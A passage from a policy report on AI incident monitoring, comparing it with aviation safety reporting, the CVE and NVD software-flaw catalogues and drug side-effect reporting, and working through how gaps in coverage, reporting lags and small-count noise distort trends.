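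The evidence gives less support to the claim that governments avoid collecting data that raises companies' liability. McGregor's own examples include US agencies that collect reports on drugs and consumer products, where lawsuits are common. By the time McGregor wrote, the EU, California and New York had all passed laws requiring reports on AI. The two state laws do fit a weaker version of the claim, because they set thresholds that few events will reach and keep the reports confidential. Worries about trade secrets and security could also explain these choices.

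### Security first, or a broader duty

McGregor recommends that governments begin with AI security incidents. Officials and companies already know how to report software flaws and usually see a benefit in it, and AI-assisted attacks are growing. This is sound advice for a voluntary federal programme without funding. H.R. 9333 partly follows it by involving the government's cybersecurity agency, but its definition of a flaw also includes safety.

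As a way to monitor harm, however, the plan starts with the incidents that are already best documented. The press covered the security intrusions of 2026 heavily, while wrongful benefit decisions and harm to chatbot users seldom reach any database. McGregor also acknowledges that security methods fit other incidents badly, so a register built around software flaws might need rebuilding before it could record a wrongful arrest. Clearly labelling the data as security data, as McGregor suggests, would at least stop readers from mistaking it for a count of all harm.

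The Future Society's proposal is broader. Companies would have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, and could choose to report near misses and operational failures. A chatbot user's suicide could then be reportable, whereas SB 53 would normally not cover it because no one had stolen the model or lost control of it. Jeanmarie mainly argues that officials now usually learn of AI failures from the media, and that comparing several companies' reports can reveal a common cause that none of them would find alone. Ben Colman, who runs the deepfake-detection company Reality Defender, adds that when companies hide a breach, only the attackers know about it.

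Thierer objects that sweeping reporting requirements are cumbersome and can produce information that isn't very useful. This is a serious problem for common harms. The developer of a popular chatbot might have to report 1,000 nearly identical cases of harmful advice, and reviewing them at two working days each would occupy about nine officials for a year. A law could avoid this by requiring a full report only for each death or major disruption, and a quarterly total, by type of harm, for everything else. Officials could read the totals in a few hours, and unlike counts from databases built from news, the totals would not fall when journalists lost interest.

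## Aviation and software security: two older reporting systems and how they have lasted

The founders of the AI Incident Database took aviation and computer security as models. American pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers have reported mistakes and hazards to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976. Researchers and software companies have used the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list since 1999 to give each known software flaw a number. Neither system relies on newspapers, and the US government funds both, though its funding has been much steadier for ASRS than for CVE.

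### What pilots get for reporting

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514, approaching Washington's Dulles Airport, misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces aviation's reporting system to that lack of shared warnings.

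The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, wanted such reports but recognised that its power to punish people would discourage them from reporting, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA. So the FAA funds the system, and NASA, the space agency, which has no power over pilots' licences, collects the reports and keeps the names confidential.

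The FAA also gives people a reason to report. When a pilot strays into controlled airspace by mistake, the FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if the pilot sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the violation must also be inadvertent and must not involve a crime, an accident or evidence of incompetence, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The protection covers only the FAA's penalties, not lawsuits.

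The bargain brings in information about safety problems as well as admissions of error. NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026), an issue of the system's monthly newsletter, prints a report from a private pilot who entered the airspace around Monterey, California, for about a minute. The pilot admitted losing track of the aircraft's position, but added that radio reception on that stretch of coast had been bad for years and suggested a site for a new transceiver. A penalty notice would probably not have recorded the reception problem or the suggestion.

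### From a dispatcher's report to an alert

Two NASA analysts screen each report within five working days. They combine reports of the same event, sometimes telephone the reporter, and choose which reports to analyse fully and put in a public database. NASA then returns the part of the form with the reporter's name, as proof of filing, and destroys the original report.

If a report describes a hazard that an organisation could fix, the analysts send that organisation an alert. NASA's *Flightkeys Program Anomalies* (2026) is one such alert. In April 2026 an airline dispatcher, who plans and follows flights from the ground, noticed that Flightkeys, a flight-planning program, was displaying official notices to pilots that the dispatcher could not find in another airline system or on the government's website. These notices warn of hazards such as a closed runway or a broken beacon. False notices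 could lead a dispatcher to plan around a hazard that does not exist, or to stop trusting real notices.

On 20 July NASA sent the report to Flightkeys without the dispatcher's name, the airline or the exact date. It also sent copies to the FAA, the accident investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), pilots' unions and trade bodies. NASA wrote that it lacked the details to judge whether the report was accurate or how serious the problem was. It sent the alert in its less urgent category, between 81 and 110 days after the event. Part of that delay may have come from the dispatcher filing late or the airline being slow to forward the report.

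NASA cannot make anyone act on an alert, but sometimes people do. After a 2023 alert about two charts that showed different directions for the same holding pattern, an FAA office confirmed the discrepancy and expected to correct the charts by October. Other hazards persist for years. In the August 2026 newsletter, a controller describes a near collision on one approach to Teterboro Airport in New Jersey. The controller wrote that colleagues had complained about the approach for years and was "absolutely begging" for a review.

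### Why reports arrive when there has been no crash

No major US passenger airline had a fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025, according to Daleo in *NTSB Slams NYT Magazine Article On Aviation Safety*. NASA kept receiving reports over that period, including 90,100 in 2014 and 106,087 in 2023. In June 2026 it received 11,992 reports and issued 35 alerts, about one for every 340 reports.

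The ten-day rule is part of the explanation, because it gives a pilot a reason to write on the day of a mistake, whether or not aviation is in the news. The airlines' own reporting programmes probably matter more now. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, estimates that 126,000 aviation reports arrive each year, of which airlines forward 107,100, or 85%. Reporting has become part of the job for pilots and flight attendants, who fill in a company form that the company's software passes on.

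The number of reports also rises and falls with the amount of flying. It fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet, and then recovered. The table shows NASA's figures alongside the NTSB's accident statistics, which Daleo quotes.

| Year | Reports to NASA | Civil aviation accidents | Accidents per 100,000 flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 65,656 | 1,141 | 5.6 |
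| 2021 | 85,541 | 1,220 | 5.2 |
| 2022 | 95,509 | 1,280 | 5.4 |
| 2023 | 106,087 | 1,214 | 4.6 |

Reports to NASA rose by 62% over these years while the accident rate fell by 18%, so using the number of reports to measure danger would have given the wrong direction. ACSF (2026) draws a similar conclusion about a voluntary programme for business aviation. The programme's reports are more complete because they do not lead to punishment, and they show where risk is concentrated, but they cannot yet show how much the risk has changed. Coverage in NASA's system is also uneven, with airline pilots writing 48% of the June 2026 reports and mechanics 2%.

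This is manageable for American aviation because the NTSB counts accidents separately and divides them by hours flown. In January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided over the Potomac River, killing 67 people. A later *New York Times Magazine* article argued that the foundations of air safety might be cracking. Daleo checked this against the regular figures. The NTSB's monthly counts add up to 1,176 accidents in 2024 and 1,156 in 2025. Aircraft, vehicles or people entered a runway when they should not have about 30 times per million take-offs and landings in both years, and 26 times per million in 2026 up to the time of the article. The magazine's claim could not have been tested without such figures, though they do not rule out strain that has yet to cause accidents.

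### What the aviation system costs

NASA puts the contract cost of processing the reports at about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 a report. Labour accounts for $2.84 million of that, enough for about 19 people if each costs $150,000 a year. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton does the work under a contract that NASA values at up to $38.4 million, which also covers a similar system for railways. The contract can run for five years, until April 2029, compared with one year for the AI Incident Database's sponsorship trial.

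The people who use the system also defend it. In 2025, NASA's routine request for public comment on renewing its permission to collect the reports drew 640 comments, overwhelmingly in support. NASA warned in the same filing that removing the protections for reporters would cause a significant loss of safety data. The FAA also seems to value such protections. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) describes a new FAA order that shields certain information from industry groups to encourage voluntary reporting.

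### Two days in April 2025

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly disclosed software flaw it catalogues its own number. CVE-2017-0144, for example, is the Windows flaw that the WannaCry ransomware exploited in 2017. If the numbering stopped, a software maker, a hospital's security team and a government agency could each describe a new flaw differently and not realise they meant the same one. The non-profit MITRE runs the programme, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) pays for it.

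On Tuesday 15 April 2025 MITRE notified the CVE Board, which helps to oversee the programme, that the contract was about to expire. The notice spread on social media, according to Tenable's *Frequently Asked Questions About the MITRE CVE Program Expiration and Renewal*, and MITRE confirmed that funding would lapse the next day. Security Boulevard's *CISA at the Last Minute Extends Funding for Crucial MITRE CVE Program* (2025) describes a frantic 24 hours in which security professionals warned of dire consequences. CISA extended the contract late that night, hours before it was due to end, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025).

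The public learned of the extension on the morning of Wednesday 16 April. Federal documents cited in The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* show a $57.8 million contract that expired that day, with an option to continue until 16 March 2026. CISA could use that option without negotiating a new agreement. An earlier decision or announcement would have prevented the scare.

On the same day, several CVE Board members launched the CVE Foundation, a non-profit intended to keep the programme stable and independent, according to Tenable's *MITRE CVE Program Funding Extended For One Year* (2025). CyberScoop's *CISA reverses course, extends MITRE CVE contract* noted that rival organisations were forming to replace the American system. CIRCL, a response team in Luxembourg, promoted GCVE, a scheme in which organisations assign numbers without a central office. The EU's cybersecurity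 agency, ENISA, opened a European Vulnerability Database in May 2025. A 2022 EU directive had already called for the database, so the scare drew attention to it but did not cause it.

The alternatives protect users against the loss of American funding. But if three catalogues each number the same flaw, somebody has to match the entries, which is the work CVE was created to spare people.

MITRE was still maintaining the CVE list for CISA in May 2026, two months after the option ran out. The CVE Board had heard on 21 January that there would be "no funding cliff in March", according to a copy of a CSO Online report on longform.social. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* cites unnamed sources for the claim that the programme appears to have moved from discretionary spending to a protected line in CISA's budget. The change should make another last-minute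 crisis less likely, though Congress and CISA still decide how much money goes into that line.

### The backlog at the National Vulnerability Database

To decide whether to worry about a flaw, a security team needs to know how severe it is and which versions of which products have it, not just its number. NIST, the federal standards agency, runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which copies new CVE records within about an hour. In a step NIST calls enrichment, contract analysts then add a severity score, a list of affected products, the type of weakness and useful references.

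In February 2024 enrichment virtually stopped. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) attributes this to a lapsed contract and a loss of funding. A larger company had bought NIST's contractor in 2021, which made the contractor ineligible for a renewal restricted to small businesses. NIST managers knew this by July 2022 but had no replacement when the contract lapsed. CISA had supplied nearly $3.8 million in the 2023 financial year, about half the database's funding, and did not renew it. The division chief responsible was unwilling to ask for more money, and NIST's leaders transferred funds only after the work had been at a near standstill for over a month.

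A new contract followed in May 2024, and NIST promised to clear the backlog by the end of September. At the start of June about 13,000 flaws were waiting. The inspector general's office calculated that NIST would have to process about 6,200 a month to clear them in time, including some 3,000 new ones. NIST had never managed more than 5,000. The new analysts did not finish their training until November, and by the end of 2025 the backlog exceeded 27,000.

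The shortage affected many people. NIST counted about 300,000 users in the 30 days before 7 April 2026. Without enrichment, they had to analyse flaws themselves or use other sources, such as commercial products, and a small organisation may be able to do neither. NIST tried to put the most dangerous flaws first, but the office looked at 226 flaws that attackers were known to be using and that NIST had not yet analysed, and found that 34% did not get prompt treatment, which it defined as one weekday. The office also surveyed people who had signed an open letter of complaint, and 75% of respondents said they relied on the database less. They were already critics, so the figure probably overstates the loss of trust among all users.

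CISA began helping to enrich records of software flaws in May 2024, but it did not coordinate with NIST, which runs the NVD, and the two agencies duplicated each other's work at least 21,000 times. Users also had trouble seeing how serious the problems were, because two fields on the NVD's public dashboard were wrong from at least March to July 2025.

On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every flaw submitted to the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Submissions had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026). NIST will now enrich flaws that attackers are known to use, aiming to do so within one day, and flaws in critical software, according to SecurityWeek's *NIST Prioritizes NVD Enrichment for CVEs in CISA KEV, Critical Software*. It will no longer automatically enrich other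 entries. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* reported that this includes older entries, and quoted NIST computer scientist Harold Booth as saying "our ability to keep up is just not there".

This is a sensible way to ration analysts' time, but if NIST stops treating the older entries as waiting, the backlog will shrink without anyone having analysed them. The inspector general's office expects more than 60,000 new flaws in 2026, so most entries may well stay unanalysed. NIST accepted all six of the office's recommendations, which include a strategic plan and a target date for the backlog.

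The office found that no statute specifies how NIST must run the database or what results it should produce. NIST's lawyers strongly disagreed and listed several laws that they said require the work, but those laws did not keep the analysts paid in February 2024. The House bill would have NIST set up a national database of AI flaws, also without dedicated money.

### The board that examined only major events

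The US also tried a body for exceptional cases, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up in 2022 with members from government and business. Gizmodo's *Trump's DHS Guts Board Investigating Chinese Hacking Group Salt Typhoon* lists the board's earlier subjects as the Log4Shell software flaw, the Lapsus$ hacking group and the 2023 break-in to Microsoft Exchange mailboxes. Late in 2024 the board took up Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-backed group that had hacked nine American telecoms companies.

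On 20 January 2025, the day of President Trump's inauguration, the acting homeland security secretary, Benjamine Huffman, ended the membership of every DHS advisory committee. His memo cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. The dismissals stopped the existing members of the Cyber Safety Review Board from continuing their Salt Typhoon review. Cybersecurity Dive noted that it was unclear from the memo whether the board would continue. Members could reapply, but one dismissed member told reporters that the board had needed a few years to work out how to investigate, and that the review was at an early stage. In Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025), Katie Moussouris, a former member, expected any successors to start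 largely from scratch, with only the interview notes to go on.

A system that routinely takes in reports is easier to restart than an investigative board. When NIST's analysts stopped work in 2024, researchers and companies kept submitting flaws and the CVE list kept growing, so NIST could return to the unprocessed entries later if it had enough analysts. The review board received no reports between investigations, so its dismissal left an unfinished inquiry and a method known mostly to its members.

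Bodies that investigate major events can last. The NTSB has investigated transport accidents since 1967. It is an independent agency with its own staff, whereas the review board consisted of advisers whom a secretary could dismiss by memo. The NTSB also counts every civil aviation accident, so it has regular work even in years without a disaster.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The FAA can encourage pilots to report by waiving penalties, because it licenses them and sets the rules they must follow. A nurse who notices dangerous advice from a chatbot has no AI licence to protect and no comparable reason to file a report. No single regulator has authority over all AI users, and more than a billion people could witness a failure.

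Engineers at the leading AI companies resemble pilots more closely. They are few, they see near misses during testing, and the new state reporting laws create penalties that a regulator could in principle waive. However, their confidentiality would be much harder to protect. An airline pilot is hard to identify among 126,000 reports a year, but an engineer who described an unusual test at one of half a dozen companies might be recognisable to colleagues even without a name on the report.

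Aviation also has published flight hours to divide by, whereas AI companies seldom release usage figures.

Software security is a better match for AI in some ways, since anyone can look for flaws without a licence. But a software flaw is easier to define than an AI harm. A researcher can name the product and version, show how the flaw works, and let others reproduce it. The maker can then release a fix. The same chatbot answer may hurt one person and amuse another, and a wrongful benefits decision can't be identified by a version number. The AI Incident Database's editors had to decide whether the Dutch childcare scandal was one incident or thousands. CVE avoids that problem by counting each flaw once, however many computers have it or criminals exploit it.

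CISA keeps a separate catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited, but the OECD's monitor adds hazards and incidents into one headline total. Separating them as CISA does would be simple and would let readers see how many hazards have gone on to cause harm.

Even with a clear definition of a flaw, people still have to judge how serious each one is. The inspector general's office had two of its cybersecurity specialists independently score each of 69 flaws using the industry's standard method. The two assessments were identical for 8 of them, or 12%. NIST replied that its own analysts get months of training and double-check every score. MIT's two reviewers had similar trouble agreeing on the severity of AI incidents. An AI database can easily copy CVE's numbering, but it would also need people to score severity and list affected products, which took an estimated 80% of the time NIST's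 analysts spent on enrichment.

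## What gaps in coverage do to the detection of new harms

Nobody can count the AI incidents that a monitor never recorded, unlike the flaws left waiting for analysis when NIST fell behind on the National Vulnerability Database. But simple arithmetic gives an idea of how long a new harm could go unnoticed because of those missing records.

### How a record can fall while harm rises

Suppose scammers with cloned voices defraud 100 people a month and a database records 10% of the cases. The number of victims later doubles while coverage drops to 3%.

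earlier: 100 cases × 10% = 10 entries

later: 200 cases × 3% = 6 entries

Readers would see a 40% fall in a harm that had doubled.

Coverage can drop like this without anyone neglecting their work. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, predicts that individual incidents may attract less press coverage as AI becomes routine. For example, local news covers a city's first cloned-voice scam but probably not its fiftieth.

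A case also has to pass several steps before it becomes an entry, and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* lists six. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it and make a record that survives. The record must then reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's rules. If 60% of cases passed each step (an invented figure), only 4.7% would pass all six. If people recognised AI's part in just 20% of cases, with the other five steps unchanged, overall coverage would fall to 1.6%. Extra editors would help mainly with picking up reports, so they could not repair most of that loss.

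### The chance of missing the first cases

If each case has the same chance *p* of getting into the record, then

chance of missing all of the first *n* cases = (1 − *p*)^*n*

With 10% coverage, the chance of missing all of the first 20 cases is about 12%. With 3% coverage it is 54%.

One entry is rarely enough to recognise a new type of harm. If it takes three, the third will come on average at the 30th case when 10% of cases are recorded, and at the 100th when 3% are. If the total number of cases doubles every four months, the lower coverage delays recognition by about seven months.

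The formula assumes that cases are recorded independently, but in practice gaps tend to cover whole groups of cases. Suppose a database records 20% of cases in half of all countries and none in the other half. Its average coverage is still 10%, but if a new scam starts in a randomly chosen country, the chance of missing the first 20 cases is 51%, not 12%. Kosovo was one such unrecorded country until an editor searched its press. Harms that build up slowly, such as a child's growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a single event to report, as *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, points out. For these harms, *p* is therefore probably close to zero everywhere.

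Publicity about one case can also make others easier to detect. After a newspaper reports a scam, other victims may recognise what happened to them and come forward. But this only helps once the first case is public.

Relying on a few contributors creates the same kind of gap. According to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), the top seven submitters supplied more than 70% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database. If a contributor who follows medical AI loses interest, the database could miss a run of 20 hospital cases while its total hardly changes.

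### What a nine-month lag costs

Even a recorded case gives no warning until it becomes public. During the wait, a steadily growing harm multiplies by

growth during the lag = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

A harm that doubles every four months grows about 4.8-fold in nine months, the longest that readers waited to learn of cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report. A fraud that started with 10 victims a month would have about 48 a month by the time the public heard of it. Roughly 220 people would have become victims in between, compared with 90 if the fraud had stayed at 10 victims a month. Reporting delays therefore do the most damage when a harm is growing quickly.

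### Why the latest months look quiet

Late reports also distort the trend in any chart that arranges incidents by the date they happened. The table shows an invented database at the end of April. Each row covers the incidents that happened in one month, and the columns show how long the editors took to enter them. A dash means that the period for those entries has not arrived yet.

| Month of event | Entered same month | 1 month later | 2 months later | 3 months later | Recorded so far | Corrected total |
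|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| February | 44 | 33 | 22 | – | 99 | 110 |
| March | 48 | 36 | – | – | 84 | 120 |
| April | 52 | – | – | – | 52 | 130 |

The number of incidents recorded so far falls by almost half between January and April, though incidents rose by 30%. Editors can correct for this using January's entries, assuming that no incidents are added after three months. They had entered 40% of January's incidents by the end of the month, 70% a month later and 90% after two months. April's 52 entries are therefore probably about 40% of its final total, which gives 130, and March's 84 are about 70%, which gives 120.

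Epidemiologists call this nowcasting. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (2023) describes it as completing a triangle of reports into a square. In practice, the percentages come from many past months, and the result's margin of error is widest for the latest month.

The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the delay. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (2024) warns that delays look too short in recent data, especially while cases are rising. In the table, the average delay for January's incidents is one month, but the average for all 335 entries made by the end of April is 0.64 months, because the slow reports from recent months are still missing. An analyst who used the shorter delay would correct too little and underestimate the rise.

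*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* applies this kind of correction to the AI Incident Database, using 1,200 incidents recorded by October 2025. *A pragmatic classification framework* uses a simpler method, with software that leaves out the most recent three months. Three months is probably too short for the AI Incident Database, where more than a third of the dated incidents added between May and July 2026 were at least four months old. Nowcasting would struggle too, because one editor's search can add a year of old cases in a week, which makes past delays a poor guide. It also can't recover cases that nobody ever reports, so January's 100 entries could include every reported incident and still represent 5% of what happened.

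### Estimating the total from two lists

Two lists of the same kind of event can give an estimate of how many cases neither of them has. Suppose one list contains 60 deepfake scams from a certain year, another contains 80, and 12 scams are on both. The first list has caught 12 of the second list's 80, or 15%. If the second list is a fair sample of all scams, the first list has caught 15% of those too, so the total is 60 ÷ 0.15 = 400. In general,

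estimated total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) ÷ cases on both

The two lists together contain 128 different scams, which leaves an estimated 272 on neither.

The method fails if both lists draw on the same news. Suppose there were 400 scams but newspapers covered only 150, and each list took its cases from those 150. The expected overlap would then be 32, and the formula would give 60 × 80 ÷ 32 = 150, leaving out the 250 scams that newspapers didn't cover. The MIT tracker takes all its cases from the AI Incident Database, so comparing the two would wrongly imply that the database had missed nothing. The OECD's monitor is a better comparison for the database, but *A pragmatic classification framework* says the two probably draw on largely overlapping sources.

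Missed matches, by contrast, make the estimate too high. If the analyst failed to match six of the 12 scams that appear on both lists, the estimate would double to 800. Lists that favour different kinds of case, such as newspaper stories and users' posts on X, also make the estimate too high because they overlap too little.

Researchers use more elaborate versions of this method to estimate hidden deaths. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) estimates that records captured about 62% to 81% of the deaths on that sea crossing. It also notes that the assumptions behind such methods are untestable, and that the estimate of hidden deaths tends to be too low when the lists depend on each other. No one appears to have published an estimate of this kind for AI incidents. Pairing a news-based list with one from police complaints or court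 filings would be the most promising approach, because a victim can go to the police without a reporter knowing.

### What is known about coverage of AI incidents

No published study appears to have measured the coverage of an AI incident database directly. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, cautions that its counts do not estimate how often such failures happen. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) uses the AI Incident Database to verify individual cases but not to measure volume, and notes that no public system matches the same case across sources. Coverage may also differ between companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, cautions that its results may differ for companies that get less press coverage.

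*A pragmatic classification framework* comes closest to measuring gaps in coverage, by comparing database entries with outside estimates for several harms. One is conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a US user's thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The paper estimated 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, while the AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The paper made its estimates by extending OpenAI's published figures to other chatbots. Those figures covered the share of weekly ChatGPT users whose conversations showed signs of suicidal planning, and how often OpenAI's models responded badly.

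Entries rose sixfold while the estimated harm rose 1.7-fold, which would mean that coverage more than tripled in a year. The numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion, since only six of the 12 entries for 2025 concerned individual users and the rest were safety tests and general warnings. Still, a reader of the database alone would have concluded that the problem was growing much faster than it probably was. The chatbots had apparently become safer per conversation, because the estimated number of conversations about suicide or self-harm tripled, outpacing the estimated harm.

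The pattern is similar for fraud. For 2025 the paper found 21 entries on deepfake investment scams in the United States, against about 4,400 investment fraud complaints to the FBI that mentioned AI, or about one entry for every 210 complaints. Older surveys suggest that only about 4.8% of fraud victims complain to a government agency or consumer body, which would put the number of victims at around 92,000. But the paper's estimate of how many victims those 21 entries represent ranges from 23 to 970,166, so dividing entries by victims doesn't give a usable coverage rate.

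The FBI received 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, the first year it listed them separately, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents of every kind, worldwide. Even if all of them had been American scams, they would have equalled 1.6% of the complaints, which gives a rough idea of the scale of the gap.

Self-driving cars are the best place to measure coverage because US regulators require companies to report certain crashes. The paper counted 537 matching reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, and researchers could check how many of those crashes appear in each news-based database. The result would not apply to fraud or chatbots, which reporters cover quite differently, but it would give a measured rate, rather than a guess, for at least one harm.

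### What drug safety research says about attention

Regulators have collected voluntary reports of drugs' side effects for about six decades, so researchers have had time to study how attention affects reporting. These reporting systems also have low coverage. *Evaluation of link between COVID-19 adjacent spike in hydroxychloroquine use* cites an estimate that about 6% of side effects reach them.

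In 1984 J. C. P. Weber observed that British reports of adverse reactions to seven anti-inflammatory drugs peaked at the end of the second year after approval and then declined. This pattern became known as the Weber effect, and textbooks still list it as a bias. British guidelines at the time asked doctors to watch new drugs especially closely for their first two years, which may explain some of it. Weber attributed the decline to fewer reports of mild reactions, and found that doctors kept reporting serious ones at a fairly constant rate.

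Later studies mostly did not find the effect. Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues (2014), in *The Weber Effect*, examined 334,984 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on 62 drugs. Reports typically rose for three quarters after approval and then stayed level. Of the 42 drugs with long enough records to test for a decline, only six showed a significant one. Arora, Jalali and Vohora (2017), in *Relevance of the Weber effect in contemporary pharmacovigilance of oncology drugs*, found that none of 15 drugs, nearly all of them cancer treatments, matched the pattern. *Diverging Safety Signals* found that one of three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy followed the pattern in the European Union.

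These results are reassuring, with some qualifications. Four of the five people who wrote the 62-drug study worked for AdverseEvents, Inc., a company whose business was analysing such reports. A steady number of reports can also hide falling coverage, because more patients usually take a drug in its second and third years, and Hoffman and colleagues had no figures on use. Arora and colleagues had sales figures for seven drugs, and reports per thousand units sold fell in the second year for five of them, though the later years followed no consistent pattern.

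Legal requirements may also help explain the steadiness. Manufacturers supply most of the reports in the FDA's database because regulations require them to. News-based AI databases don't receive mandatory reports, so they are probably more exposed to the loss of interest that Weber described.

Publicity can increase reporting. In 2017 New Zealand switched 45,000 patients to a different generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted an average of six reports of side effects a month before the media coverage began. The average rose to 79 during four months of television coverage in 2018, then fell back to about the earlier level. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the programmes had mentioned, rose from fewer than one a month to 24. MacKrill and colleagues attribute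 the increase mainly to the nocebo effect, in which people experience side effects because they expect them. The counts alone don't show how much of the increase came from patients who already had symptoms but hadn't reported them.

Official warnings seem to have less influence on reporting than television does. Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014), in *Stimulated Reporting*, examined FDA alerts for 100 drugs. For 43 of them, they could also test a sham alert, an arbitrary date five quarters before the real one. Reports rose by at least 50% in the half-year after seven of the real alerts and seven of the sham ones. The comparison may understate the effect, because at the sham date the drugs were newer and their use was probably growing faster. Even so, a surge after publicity is evidently something to check for in each case rather than assume.

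### Severe events, late reports and noise

We can reasonably hope that severe events will become public even without monitoring. Weber's finding about serious reactions supports this, and so do the Mediterranean estimates, in which records captured a larger share of deaths than of fatal incidents, so the missed incidents tended to be smaller. If half of all deaths from some AI failure became public, the chance of missing all of the first three would be one in eight.

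But people must also connect the event with its cause, and they failed to do so with the painkiller rofecoxib. Regulators approved it in 1999, and its manufacturer withdrew it in September 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018) compared two ways of detecting the risk. In the World Health Organization's database of voluntary reports, the first report of a heart attack linked to the drug arrived in late 2003, and reports did not cross the statistical warning threshold until the last quarter of 2004, after the withdrawal. Doctors and hospitals keep medical records for every patient, and the records of about 30 million Europeans contained a strong signal by the third quarter of 2000.

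A heart attack is about as severe as a side effect gets, and patients and doctors noticed the attacks. They had little reason to blame the drug, because people who take such painkillers often have a higher risk of heart disease anyway. Families and doctors likewise have little reason to suspect that a chatbot played a part in a suicide if nobody looks at the person's conversations with it. Patadia and colleagues knew in hindsight which drug to examine, and they did not adjust for other causes of heart attacks. They also allow that waiting for access to the data could have delayed detection by six months to a year, which would still have left a lead of about three years.

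Rofecoxib also shows that late reports do little for detection. Of the 2,422 heart attacks in the voluntary database, 2,260 happened before the drug was withdrawn but were reported afterward, when the reports could add to the drug's history but could no longer serve as a warning. Filling old gaps is still valuable for AI monitoring because it restores the baseline for judging the next few years. Anthropic's search of its old test runs, for example, corrected the date of an intrusion to April. But people search old records for the kinds of harm they have already heard of, so if someone fills a gap from 2023 in 2026, they will add many deepfakes and chatbot failures but few examples of harms that nobody has named yet.

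Noise is the most serious of the three worries. Patadia and colleagues judged that the many late rofecoxib reports had minimal value, and New Zealand's regulators had to handle hundreds of reports about a medicine they regarded as pharmaceutically identical to the old one. An AI database that accepted every complaint after a frightening news story would have the same problem.

However, low coverage also makes the counts noisy, because small counts vary a lot by chance. Suppose 100 cases of some harm occur every month. At 3% coverage the database records an average of three a month, and by chance alone it will record six or more, an apparent doubling, about once a year. At 10% coverage the average is 10, and 20 or more will appear by chance about once in 24 years. MIT's tracker sorts incidents into 24 narrow areas of risk. If each averaged three a month, about two would seem to double in a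 typical month with no change in the underlying harm.

Extra reports add noise mainly when coverage changes suddenly or when nobody checks them. A database that steadily records 5% of cases is a better guide to trends than one that swings between 3% and 10%, since that swing alone can more than triple the count. One way to look for such swings is to compare recorded incidents with the volume of posts on X, as the Loss of Control Observatory does. News-based databases could make a similar check by publishing how many submissions they receive and accept each month.
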